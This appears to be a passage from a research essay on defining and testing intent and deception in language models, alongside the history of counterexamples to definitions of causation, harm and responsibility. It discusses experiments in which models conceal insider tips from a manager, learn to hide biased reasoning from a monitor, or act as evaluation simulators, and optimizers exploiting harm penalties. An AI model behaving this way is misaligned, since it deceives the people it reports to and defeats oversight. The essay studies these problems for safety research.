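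Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Teaching the user would then have been unintentional, as in the case of Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian he ran over was his uncle. Or GPT-4 may have recognised the text all along, and naming the explosive led it to give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. In that case it may have intended to teach the user.

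The added sentence does two things at once, since it names the explosive and says that the user already knows how to make it. A better experiment would vary them separately:

| Addition to the request | Expected if the name matters | Expected if the user's knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | translates | translates |
| "I already know everything in this text" | translates | refuses |
| "This text explains how to make C-4" | refuses | translates |
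| "I already know how to make C-4" | refuses | refuses |

Ward and colleagues tested only the cases in the first and last rows, where the predictions are the same. Summerfield and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's breathing. The name of the explosive may have been a similar cue.

A refusal in the third row would undermine the naive reading, but it would not show which of the two explanations is right, because both predict it. The explanations differ over whether GPT-4 had recognised the text before anyone named the explosive, and asking it afterwards would not settle this. Shkolnikov told two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so no run could contain a choice of its own. Yet when he later asked which option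 they had chosen, the models named one, and their answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt specified the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A model can therefore report an earlier choice that it never made, and GPT-4 might also say it had recognised the text earlier when it had not.

A tester with access to GPT-4's internal activations could check directly whether the model recognized that the original request was about explosives. The usual tool is a probe, a classifier that researchers train on activations, in this case to distinguish texts about explosives from other texts. If the probe detected that topic while GPT-4 was reading the request, the first explanation would become much less likely.

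A probe cannot show that the model used the information found in its activations. To test that, one would have to edit the activations and see whether the answer changed. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes edits that produce the expected answer through later computation that does not occur when the unedited model gives that answer. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the same edit could have opposite effects in an empty prompt and in a full conversation.

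### Is a new sentence an intervention?

A sentence in a prompt, unlike an intervention in a causal model, can change what the language model infers about upstream events. If an ambulance is on the way, somebody has probably described the symptoms to a dispatcher, who may have recommended aspirin. GPT-4's advice could change because of the ambulance, the conversation with the dispatcher or the aspirin.

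The tester can't avoid the problem by keeping the guarantee secret. The definition depends on which policy the agent would choose if the outcome were guaranteed, so the agent must know about the guarantee before it acts. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of intervention in a game "pre-policy". A language model learns about a new scenario from its prompt, so the tester has to include the guarantee there and control for whatever else it conveys.

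Rewording a prompt can also change a model's answers about as much as changing the factor being tested. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, which was not a statistically distinguishable difference. When they rechecked an earlier study's evidence that patients' gender and writing style affected medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance against a paraphrasing baseline. The method still detected a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from biographies.

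To decide whether a policy has changed, a tester can therefore sample many answers to the original prompt, to the prompt with the guarantee, and to paraphrases that alter about as many words. The policy counts as changed only if the guarantee shifts the answers more than the paraphrases do. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of the answers, because a fall from 95% to 85% is a real change even though the favoured answer stays the same. If paraphrasing affected GPT-4's advice as often as it affected DeepSeek-R1's answers, a single pair of exchanges would show a change about one time in seven even without any intent.

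Inserting text into a model's reasoning can also change what the model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. A sentence supporting the action the model already favoured raised that action's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. A tester who adds the guarantee to the model's reasoning therefore needs a separate baseline for text inserted there.

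### Finding out what the model believes

A test for deception also has to establish that the speaker does not believe what it says. The behavioural test of belief involves telling the model whether the claim is true, which the tester again has to do through the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes three ways the results can be misleading.

A model may have acquired a habit that happens to deceive. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It could have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or just have learned to write harshly about applicants of some nationalities. Varying what the model is told the monitor can detect would help to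 distinguish these explanations, because a habit would not change with what the model was told.

The model may also treat the scenario as fiction. One test prompt casts it as a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and gaze, as a novelist might. When asked what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

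A prompt may change the belief the tester is trying to measure. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* concludes that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

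All three problems arise because a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. We can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants. But if a model says that a cracked engine is sound, it may know about the crack and want a sale, or it may be trying to help and be mistaken. A test for intent has to assume something about the model's beliefs, and a test for belief has to assume something about its goals, so a wrong assumption can make either test's result wrong.

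One response is to drop intent and look for statements the model believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) calls these knowing falsehoods and gives several sufficient conditions for belief. For example, a model believes a claim if it predicts its training texts well and could not have done so without internalising the claim. This approach avoids the need to identify an aim, but it misses true statements that mislead.

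*Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence for misalignment, describes tests of whether a detector responds to intent or only to false text. In these tests, the model is sarcastic, plays a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, or translates somebody else's lie. The text is false in each case, but the model is not trying to fool the user, so a detector of deceptive intent should not flag it.

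The tester also needs an account of the listener's beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) assumes a naive listener who takes each stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. This lets the tester calculate the listener's beliefs, but a buyer who distrusts car sellers would form different ones.

### Could developers train a model to report its beliefs?

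Much of this would be unnecessary if a model reliably answered questions about its own beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee such answers. They call an answer honest if it gives the value most probable in the agent's own causal model, given what the agent observes, and truthful if it gives the actual value.

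Suppose an engineer trains a model to label code as correct or incorrect, and the engineer's own labels are always right during training. A model that reports what it believes can get a perfect score, but so can one that predicts what the engineer would say, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. The two give different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model then labels the code incorrect, while the simulator labels it correct.

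By their Theorem 5.2, a training method may produce the simulator if two conditions hold:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.
- The method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in all the training conditions.

The theorem shows that the wrong agent is possible, but does not show how likely it is. The stronger Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is a simulator, because an honest agent would score lower whenever the evaluator was wrong.

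Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent use the same set of variables, and that the agent never misperceives what it observes. Both assumptions make honesty easier to define, so the impossibility does not seem to result from them. But real models may not satisfy them. If GPT-4 has no variable for "the user knows how to make C-4", it is unclear what an honest answer about that variable would be, or what it would mean to guarantee its value.

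Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's answer does not affect its utility through anything else in the environment. That excludes the usual case of deception, in which the speaker gains from what the listener then does.

The results do not rule out methods that favor some agents over others that are equally capable. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback during training, but they do not offer a solution. The same ambiguity affects an audit, because the honest model and the simulator both pass if the auditors ask only questions they know the answers to.

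### Changing what the recipient knows

Shkolnikov also tested whether a model's preference for a false answer depends on the chance of misleading somebody. Gemma and Qwen each played Alpha, a trading system that had bought shares after a tip about a merger and now had to report to a manager, Amy. In one version of the prompt, Amy knew only what the report would contain. In the other, she had already seen the tip. Alpha was then asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement.

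Shkolnikov compared the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no" before either was selected. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the answer they give may not be the most probable one. In another of his experiments, about one in five sampled answers was false in the cases where sampling could produce a false answer, even though the models often assigned the true answer a higher probability.

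With no money at stake, both models favoured concealment more when Amy did not know. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Framing of the question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 59 | 25 |
| Negative | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 33 | 13 |

The experiment is close to the definition's test for intent. That test would guarantee that Amy stays ignorant of the tip, whereas Shkolnikov makes it impossible to mislead her. Either way, Alpha's report can no longer affect what she believes about the tip, so a model that conceals the tip in order to mislead her no longer has a reason to conceal it.

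However, the version in which Amy knows also includes the statement that the merger "was communicated to you before it was public", which answers the question. This reminder could make "yes" more likely even if the model ignored Amy. A control could give the same information to somebody who will never see the report or speak to Amy. Shkolnikov reports that a follow-up on the wording of the recipient's beliefs was inconclusive. The effect of the framing is another reason for caution, because Amy's knowledge is the same however the question is put.

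The choice of answers also affects the result. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", its only alternative to lying is to confess. The test can't identify a model that would otherwise decline to comment, even though the reference set in the definition of intent would normally include declining.

Other results suggest that the models were not simply pursuing the goals in their prompts. Telling Gemma that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns increased its preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing returns, their preference for concealment should have fallen when it meant losing the gains. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs correctly fell below his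 standard.

Shkolnikov also compared giving the models an objective and a motive for concealment with giving them the tactic itself, which was to attribute the trade to public analysis. Supplying the tactic increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models could still have learned any tactic not in the prompt from their training data. He therefore concludes that the experiments do not show that the model has a deceptive objective of its own.

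### What each result licenses

If the guarantee changes a model's behaviour more than paraphrases and control sentences do, the tester may conclude that the behaviour depends on whether the model has been told that the outcome is secure. To call this intent, the tester must also assume that the model took the guarantee to be true and that nothing else the guarantee conveyed explains the change. Even then, the result applies only to the scenario tested. It does not show whether the aim came from the prompt, a role or training, which matters for predicting what the model will do under different instructions.

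Deception requires more than intent, because the listener must also have a false belief that the speaker does not share. In the aspirin trial, GPT-4 may well have intended the user to get help, but there is no reason to think it deceived anyone.

If the model's choice doesn't change, the tester can conclude only that guaranteeing the outcome was not enough to change it. The outcome could still be one of several reasons for its choice, or the model could have been indifferent between its options once the outcome was guaranteed and kept its original answer. The model may also not have believed the guarantee, which complicates safety testing because a model that recognises a test scenario as artificial has little reason to trust what the tester guarantees.

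## What the history of counterexamples predicts

The definitions of intent and deception that a tester would apply to a language model are less than ten years old, and few older definitions went that long without a counterexample. How worrying this is depends on how quickly the counterexamples came, how researchers responded, and whether the same problems recurred.

### Eight definitions and their early counterexamples

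| Definition | Counterexample | Years between | First reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation, original (2001) | Loading the gun that nobody fired (2003) | 2 | Change the definition |
| Causation, updated (2005) | The antidote in unpoisoned coffee (2005) | 0 | Add normality |
| Causation, modified (2015) | The obedient follower (2018) | 3 | Accept the verdict |
| Causation, counterfactual NESS (2020) | The railway switch (2026) | 6 | Open |
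| Causation, productive (2026) | Billy waits, ready to throw (2026) | 0 | Change the model |
| Harm against a default action (2022) | Preemption (2022) | 0 | Let the modeller choose causal paths |
| Harm against a default utility (2022) | The drowning soldier (2022) | 0 | Leave it to theories of causation |
| Intent, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) | The student's job (2018) | 0 | Add a variable |

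Five of the eight definitions met a counterexample in the year they appeared, and the longest interval was six years. These intervals don't give a failure rate, because the sample is small and contains only definitions well known enough to attract objections. Some of the definitions may have met earlier objections, so each interval is an upper limit. In some of the same-year cases, the authors reported the problem themselves. The railway switch and antidote examples were in print before several of these definitions, so some definitions implied an unpopular verdict on a known case when they were published.

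The table supports the weaker claim that no prominent definition in it has gone long without a published counterexample. The intervals between definition and counterexample also show no sign of getting longer.

### What the repairs did

Only one of the seven replies in the table changed the definition. Four gave the modeller something new to choose: a ranking of worlds, a set of causal paths, or extra variables. Halpern had already written in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that disagreements about causes often come down to disagreements about the model. He claimed that the formalism describes such differences carefully, but not that it settles them.

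In the same paper, Halpern argues that it is not enough to let the modeller rule out some imagined circumstances as far-fetched, as the 2005 definition did. No fixed list of such circumstances can work, he argues, because what counts as far-fetched has to depend on what actually happened. So the modeller has to supply much more than a list, namely a way of comparing worlds.

Repairs also tend to reopen old cases. The clearest example is the series of normality conditions in Halpern's 2016 book, which Rosenberg and Glymour follow one by one, checking each against the story in which Billy's rock arrives late:

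- A witness must be at least as normal as the actual world. This can exclude the witness for Suzy's throw, as it does for the fake rescue.
- Candidate causes compete, and the one with the most normal witness wins. The most normal witness is now the world in which neither child throws, so again Suzy's throw is not a cause by itself.
- Normality becomes the probability of a set of situations. Suzy's throw is a cause only if Billy probably doesn't throw or is a poor shot, and the story says he never misses.
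- The witness that needs the fewest interventions wins. Suzy's best witness needs two, but so does the world in which neither child throws, and that world serves equally well for Billy.

Halpern added the last condition to handle a case in which a lamp lights when two switches match. One person sets a switch, and a second person sees this and sets the other to match. Halpern thinks that only the second person's action caused the light. Undoing that action takes one intervention, while undoing the first person's takes two, since we must also stop the second person from following. Counting interventions gives the verdict he wants for the lamp, but it also penalizes holding variables at their actual values, which is how the modified definition works.

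Even the 2005 repair, known as the updated definition, is incomplete. It was meant to stop A's loading of B's gun from counting as a cause of the prisoner's death when B never fired and C shot him. Beckers changes one detail of this example in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), so that C fires only if B does not. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would have held his fire and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him, so A's loading is part of a cause under the modified definition. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the updated one, so A's loading still counts as a cause under the definition designed to exclude it.

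The variable that Halpern proposed for the original story, whether B fires a loaded gun, also works here. If we hold it at "no" and suppose that B pulled the trigger, C doesn't shoot and the prisoner lives. B's not shooting is then a cause by itself, so the minimality condition removes A. The story returned after eighteen years, and the repair that still worked was the change to the model.

Simple but-for cases have held up better. Halpern proved that all three versions count but-for causes as causes, and later disputes have mostly been about other cases. But adding a normality ranking can change the verdict even on but-for cases. Suppose a gardener waters her plants as usual and they survive. Watering is a but-for cause of their survival, but a world in which she neglects them is less normal than the actual one, so watering doesn't count as a cause under the first of the normality conditions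 above. Halpern noticed this and moved to the second condition because of it. A verdict on a but-for case is therefore safe only if nobody adds a normality ranking to fix a different problem.

### Responsibility as a test of inheritance

If a larger definition inherits the faults of the definition of causation inside it, then replacing the definition of causation should change how the larger one classifies the cases on which the old and new definitions of causation disagree. Beckers makes this replacement for moral responsibility. He starts from a scheme in which an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent's action caused it and the agent believed that some other action would have avoided responsibility. He then compares ways of defining these two conditions.

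The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees define the first using the NESS test, in a form that allows only direct causes. This form cannot represent a case in which one bullet kills because it arrives before another. Allowing chains of NESS causes solves that problem but creates a worse one. If one assassin decides not to shoot and a second kills the victim, a chain of NESS causes leads from the first assassin's decision to the death. With a little more detail about what he believed, he counts as responsible for the killing.

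Halpern's modified definition avoids both results. However, it does not count the obedient follower as a cause, and it counts the man who loaded the unfired gun as at least partly a cause in the new version of the story. Beckers therefore uses his own counterfactual NESS definition, which gives the usual verdict in all of these cases.

That definition has faults of its own, but at least one does not carry over to responsibility. The definition counts the flip of a railway switch as a cause of the train's arrival when the model has a variable for each track. Beckers's condition on belief requires that the agent thought another action would either make the outcome less likely, or leave it equally likely but make the agent less likely to have caused it. The engineer who flips the switch knows that the train will arrive either way and that either choice would count as causing the arrival. He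 therefore does not meet the condition and is not responsible for the arrival.

Counterfactual NESS does not block the fake rescue, in which an assassin poisons the coffee only because a bodyguard has already put in an antidote. If the bodyguard knows this, the victim survives whatever the bodyguard does, but under counterfactual NESS he causes the survival only if he adds the antidote. He therefore meets the condition's second part and is responsible for saving somebody who would not have been in danger without him. These two cases suggest that counterexamples are sometimes inherited but not always, so somebody has to work through each borrowed case to find out.

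The condition on belief can also fail when the definition of causation is not at fault. Beckers describes a bomb that explodes if either of two switches is on. One assassin controls the second switch and thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on the first. If he turns his switch on, the explosion is certain, but because of how the detonators are wired, he causes it only if the first switch is off, which has a 40% chance. If he leaves his switch off, he causes the explosion whenever the first is on, which has a 60% chance. Braham and van Hees hold agents responsible for failing to minimize the chance of causing the outcome, so their definition does not hold him responsible if he turns his switch on, even though doing so guarantees the explosion.

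A rule based only on the probability of the outcome, adapted from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, handles the bomb but fails for a firing squad. If each of ten marksmen is certain that the others will fire, none of them changes the probability of death, so under this rule none of them is responsible. Beckers's two-part condition handles both cases by putting the probability of the outcome first and using the probability of causing it to break ties.

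He says that definitions of blame and praise would have to combine responsibility with harm, and possibly with intention. The definition of harm he published with Chockler and Halpern uses the modified definition of causation, so a definition of blame built from these parts could contain two definitions of causation that disagree about the obedient follower. All of these definitions depend on the standard account of counterfactuals, which assumes that nothing in the model affects the background factors. Park and colleagues object that this assumption is often unreasonable, for example in a model of supply and demand.

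### The stone soup objection

Glymour et al. (2010) argue in *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* that the trouble lies in the method. Philosophers generalize from their intuitions about a tiny share of the possible cases, and no such sample can determine a definition for all the others. The ranch vote example comes from this essay.

The whole literature relies on a few dozen stories, far fewer than the number of possible causal models, even counting only those with five votes, a single equation and no intermediate variables. Five votes with two options each can turn out in 32 ways, and a voting rule assigns one of two results to each way, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. Many are the same rule with the voters, options or results relabelled. There are at most 7,680 such relabellings (120 orders of the voters, times 32 ways of swapping their options, times 2 ways of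 swapping the results), which leaves more than half a million distinct rules.

The number is less damaging than it looks, because a few examples can be enough when a principle connects them, just as we can trust addition without checking every pair of numbers. The objection is strong against definitions supported only by a list of verdicts, as the 2005 clause came close to being. It has less force against Beckers's attempt to start from what "necessary" and "sufficient" mean, or against Halpern's theorems, which hold in every model. But a principle helps only if people accept it when it conflicts with their firm judgment about a story, and the obedient follower case suggests that many will not.

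### Unsettled definitions at work

The other reply is that a definition only has to be good enough for its purpose. In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) describe the definition of actual causation as "still under debate" and then use Halpern's modified version as a solid basis for software. They think the main obstacle to using it for explanations is finding the causes. Other researchers had already encoded the definition for standard logic solvers, built tools that turn formal models of computer systems into causal models, and adapted it to temporal logic, which engineers use to check how a program behaves over time. The solver methods need every equation and work only for two-valued variables. Reyd and colleagues' algorithms need only a way to test what would happen under an intervention and a rough measure of how close the outcome came to changing, but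 the list of causes they produce is approximate.

A hypothetical bank in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) shows what the definition adds. The bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank turns her down. Neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause, since a man with her credit would have failed the check and a woman with good credit would have been rejected without one. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs, tends to split responsibility about evenly between the two. Under the modified definition, we hold fixed that Alice did not fail a credit check and suppose that she was a man. She then gets the loan, so her gender is the cause and her credit is not.

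This verdict has the same weakness as the one about Suzy's throw. It requires a variable for failing the check and a world in which a man with bad credit does not fail, contrary to the bank's own rule. A modeller who excluded such worlds as abnormal would no longer get the right answer.

Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search for a single witness with an average over many, which gives each candidate cause a score that sampling can estimate. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. In a synthetic model, the scores agreed with the definition of actual causation in all ten checks. In another example, holding the right variables fixed increased the gap between a cause and an intermediate variable from 0.034 to 0.133. The method also worked on models too large for an exact search, with a limit of one hour on cheap hardware,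 and on a deployed model trained on millions of data points. However, sampling can miss a rare witness, and in the worst case finding one takes as much computation as the exact search.

The ten checks cover simple dependence, overdetermination, preemption and irrelevant variables. There is little dispute about these cases, except over the wording for overdetermination. The checks do not include a switch, a fake rescue or an obedient follower, so the agreement is good evidence that the method works in cases the definition handles correctly, but little evidence about the rest.

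In these uses, unlike in a murder trial, people can also check the definition's answer without relying on intuition. An engineer can replace the part identified as the cause and see whether the machine works, and a bank can change its rule and see who gets a loan. When such a test is available, the definition can be wrong about half the stories in the literature and still be useful.

### Where alignment differs

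Unlike philosophers of causation, AI alignment researchers can stipulate what "harm" or "impact" means in a specification without claiming to capture the ordinary word. A strange verdict about a golf club then counts against such a definition only if it leads a system to do something bad. In this respect, the record of counterexamples makes the prospects for alignment look worse than they are.

In another respect, the history of counterexamples makes the definitions look better than they are. A philosopher's counterexample has to be short and convincing, and a person has to think of it. If a definition is part of a training objective, an optimizer tries huge numbers of policies and keeps those that score well, including any that score well because the definition is wrong. The failure need not be interesting, or even understandable, to a reader.

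Such an optimizer can exploit preemption. Suppose two factory controllers each score 1 for dumping waste, minus twice the counterfactual harm to the fish, where the default is not to dump. Either load is enough to kill all the fish, which counts as a harm of 1. A controller that is alone on the river doesn't dump, because dumping would score −1. If the other controller is dumping, the fish would die anyway, so the harm is 0 and dumping scores 1. Both dumping is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which neither is penalized. Neither dumping is also an equilibrium, but each controller then scores 0, so controllers that learned together would have a reason to settle on both dumping.

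Work on side effects provides a second record, closer to alignment. From about 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Alexander Turner and others studied penalties for changing the environment more than a task requires. Every such penalty needs a baseline, just as a definition of harm needs a default. In one of their test cases, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and a robot earns a reward for taking it off. With illustrative figures of 1 for the rescue and a penalty of 0.5 whenever the state of the vase differs from the baseline, the scores are:

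| What the robot does | Baseline: the starting state | Baseline: never acting | Baseline: not acting at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the vase breaks | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and leaves it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescues the vase, then puts it back to break | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing with the starting state works here, but it fails when the belt carries sushi that a diner is about to eat. Eating the sushi would change the starting state, so the robot has a reason to stop the diner. Comparing with what would have happened if the robot had never acted removes that reason. But it gives the robot a reason to collect its reward for rescuing the vase and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting. The third baseline, updated at each step, is what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. After the rescue, doing nothing would leave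 the vase whole, so putting it back adds another 0.5 to the penalty.

The third baseline fails in turn when we want the robot to offset the effects of its own actions. A robot opens the front door to run an errand, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door.

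Like the normality conditions, each new baseline handled the case it was designed for and failed on another. Here, however, the optimizer acts on the failure. In small grid worlds, agents trained with the first two baselines did interfere and offset. A penalty on counterfactual harm counts only losses, so it would at least not reward the robot for putting the vase back. But it would not penalize this either, because the vase would have broken under the default action.

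### Predictions for four uses

| Use | Who looks for failures | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The optimizer, throughout training | Exploits where an outcome would have happened anyway or the baseline can shift |
| Evaluation | Test designers, and developers who want to pass | Stable verdicts in but-for scenarios, disputes about the model elsewhere |
| Legal standard | Opposing lawyers | Arguments about variables and defaults more than about the definition |
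| Aid to thought | Other researchers | More counterexamples within a few years, at little cost |

The prediction about training objectives matters most but has the least direct support, since the evidence comes from grid worlds and calculations instead of large systems. It still suggests where designers could look first. Testing two trained agents, when each could be excused for a harm because the other would have caused it anyway, is more urgent than testing another version of the railway switch example.

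An evaluator has more control because they can write the scenario without backup causes. If a model's lie is the only thing that could have produced a sale, the competing definitions of causation agree that the lie caused it. An evaluator who needs to study several agents with the same aim can't remove the backup causes, and should expect the verdict to depend on how the scenario is modelled.

Lawyers would search a definition for loopholes as an optimizer does, but far more slowly. A judge can also refuse to apply a definition that clears the obedient follower, a safeguard that a reward function lacks. Rosenberg and Glymour nevertheless hope that Halpern's theory never reaches the courts. Their warning applies most to a court that takes a model's output as its verdict, and less to one that makes each side state its variables and defaults and then decides for itself.

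A counterexample is almost a benefit to someone who only wants to think clearly. Researchers learned from the story of the unfired gun to ask whether B fired, regardless of whether the clause they wrote in response held up.

### A procedure for proposing a definition

1. State the use, and what would count as failure in that use. For a training objective, this is a kind of behaviour. For a legal standard, it is a verdict that a court could not accept.
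2. List the definitions that the new one borrows, and run it on the cases that defeated them. A definition of intent or deception should face at least late preemption, the obedient follower, the switch and the fake rescue. Record which faults the new conditions block and which they let through.
3. Vary the model. Add the variables that an investigator would ask about, widen the range of values, change the default, and report every verdict that changes. For small models a computer can try all the equations and list those on which two definitions disagree, which would reach well beyond the stock stories. If the definition will serve as an objective, train an agent on it in a small environment and watch what the agent does.
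4. Publish the failures with the definition, including those that have no repair. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner printed the case of the student's job in 2018. Ward and colleagues' definition of 2024 has the same minimality condition and gives the same odd verdict, and anyone who wants to use it can find the problem in the earlier paper.
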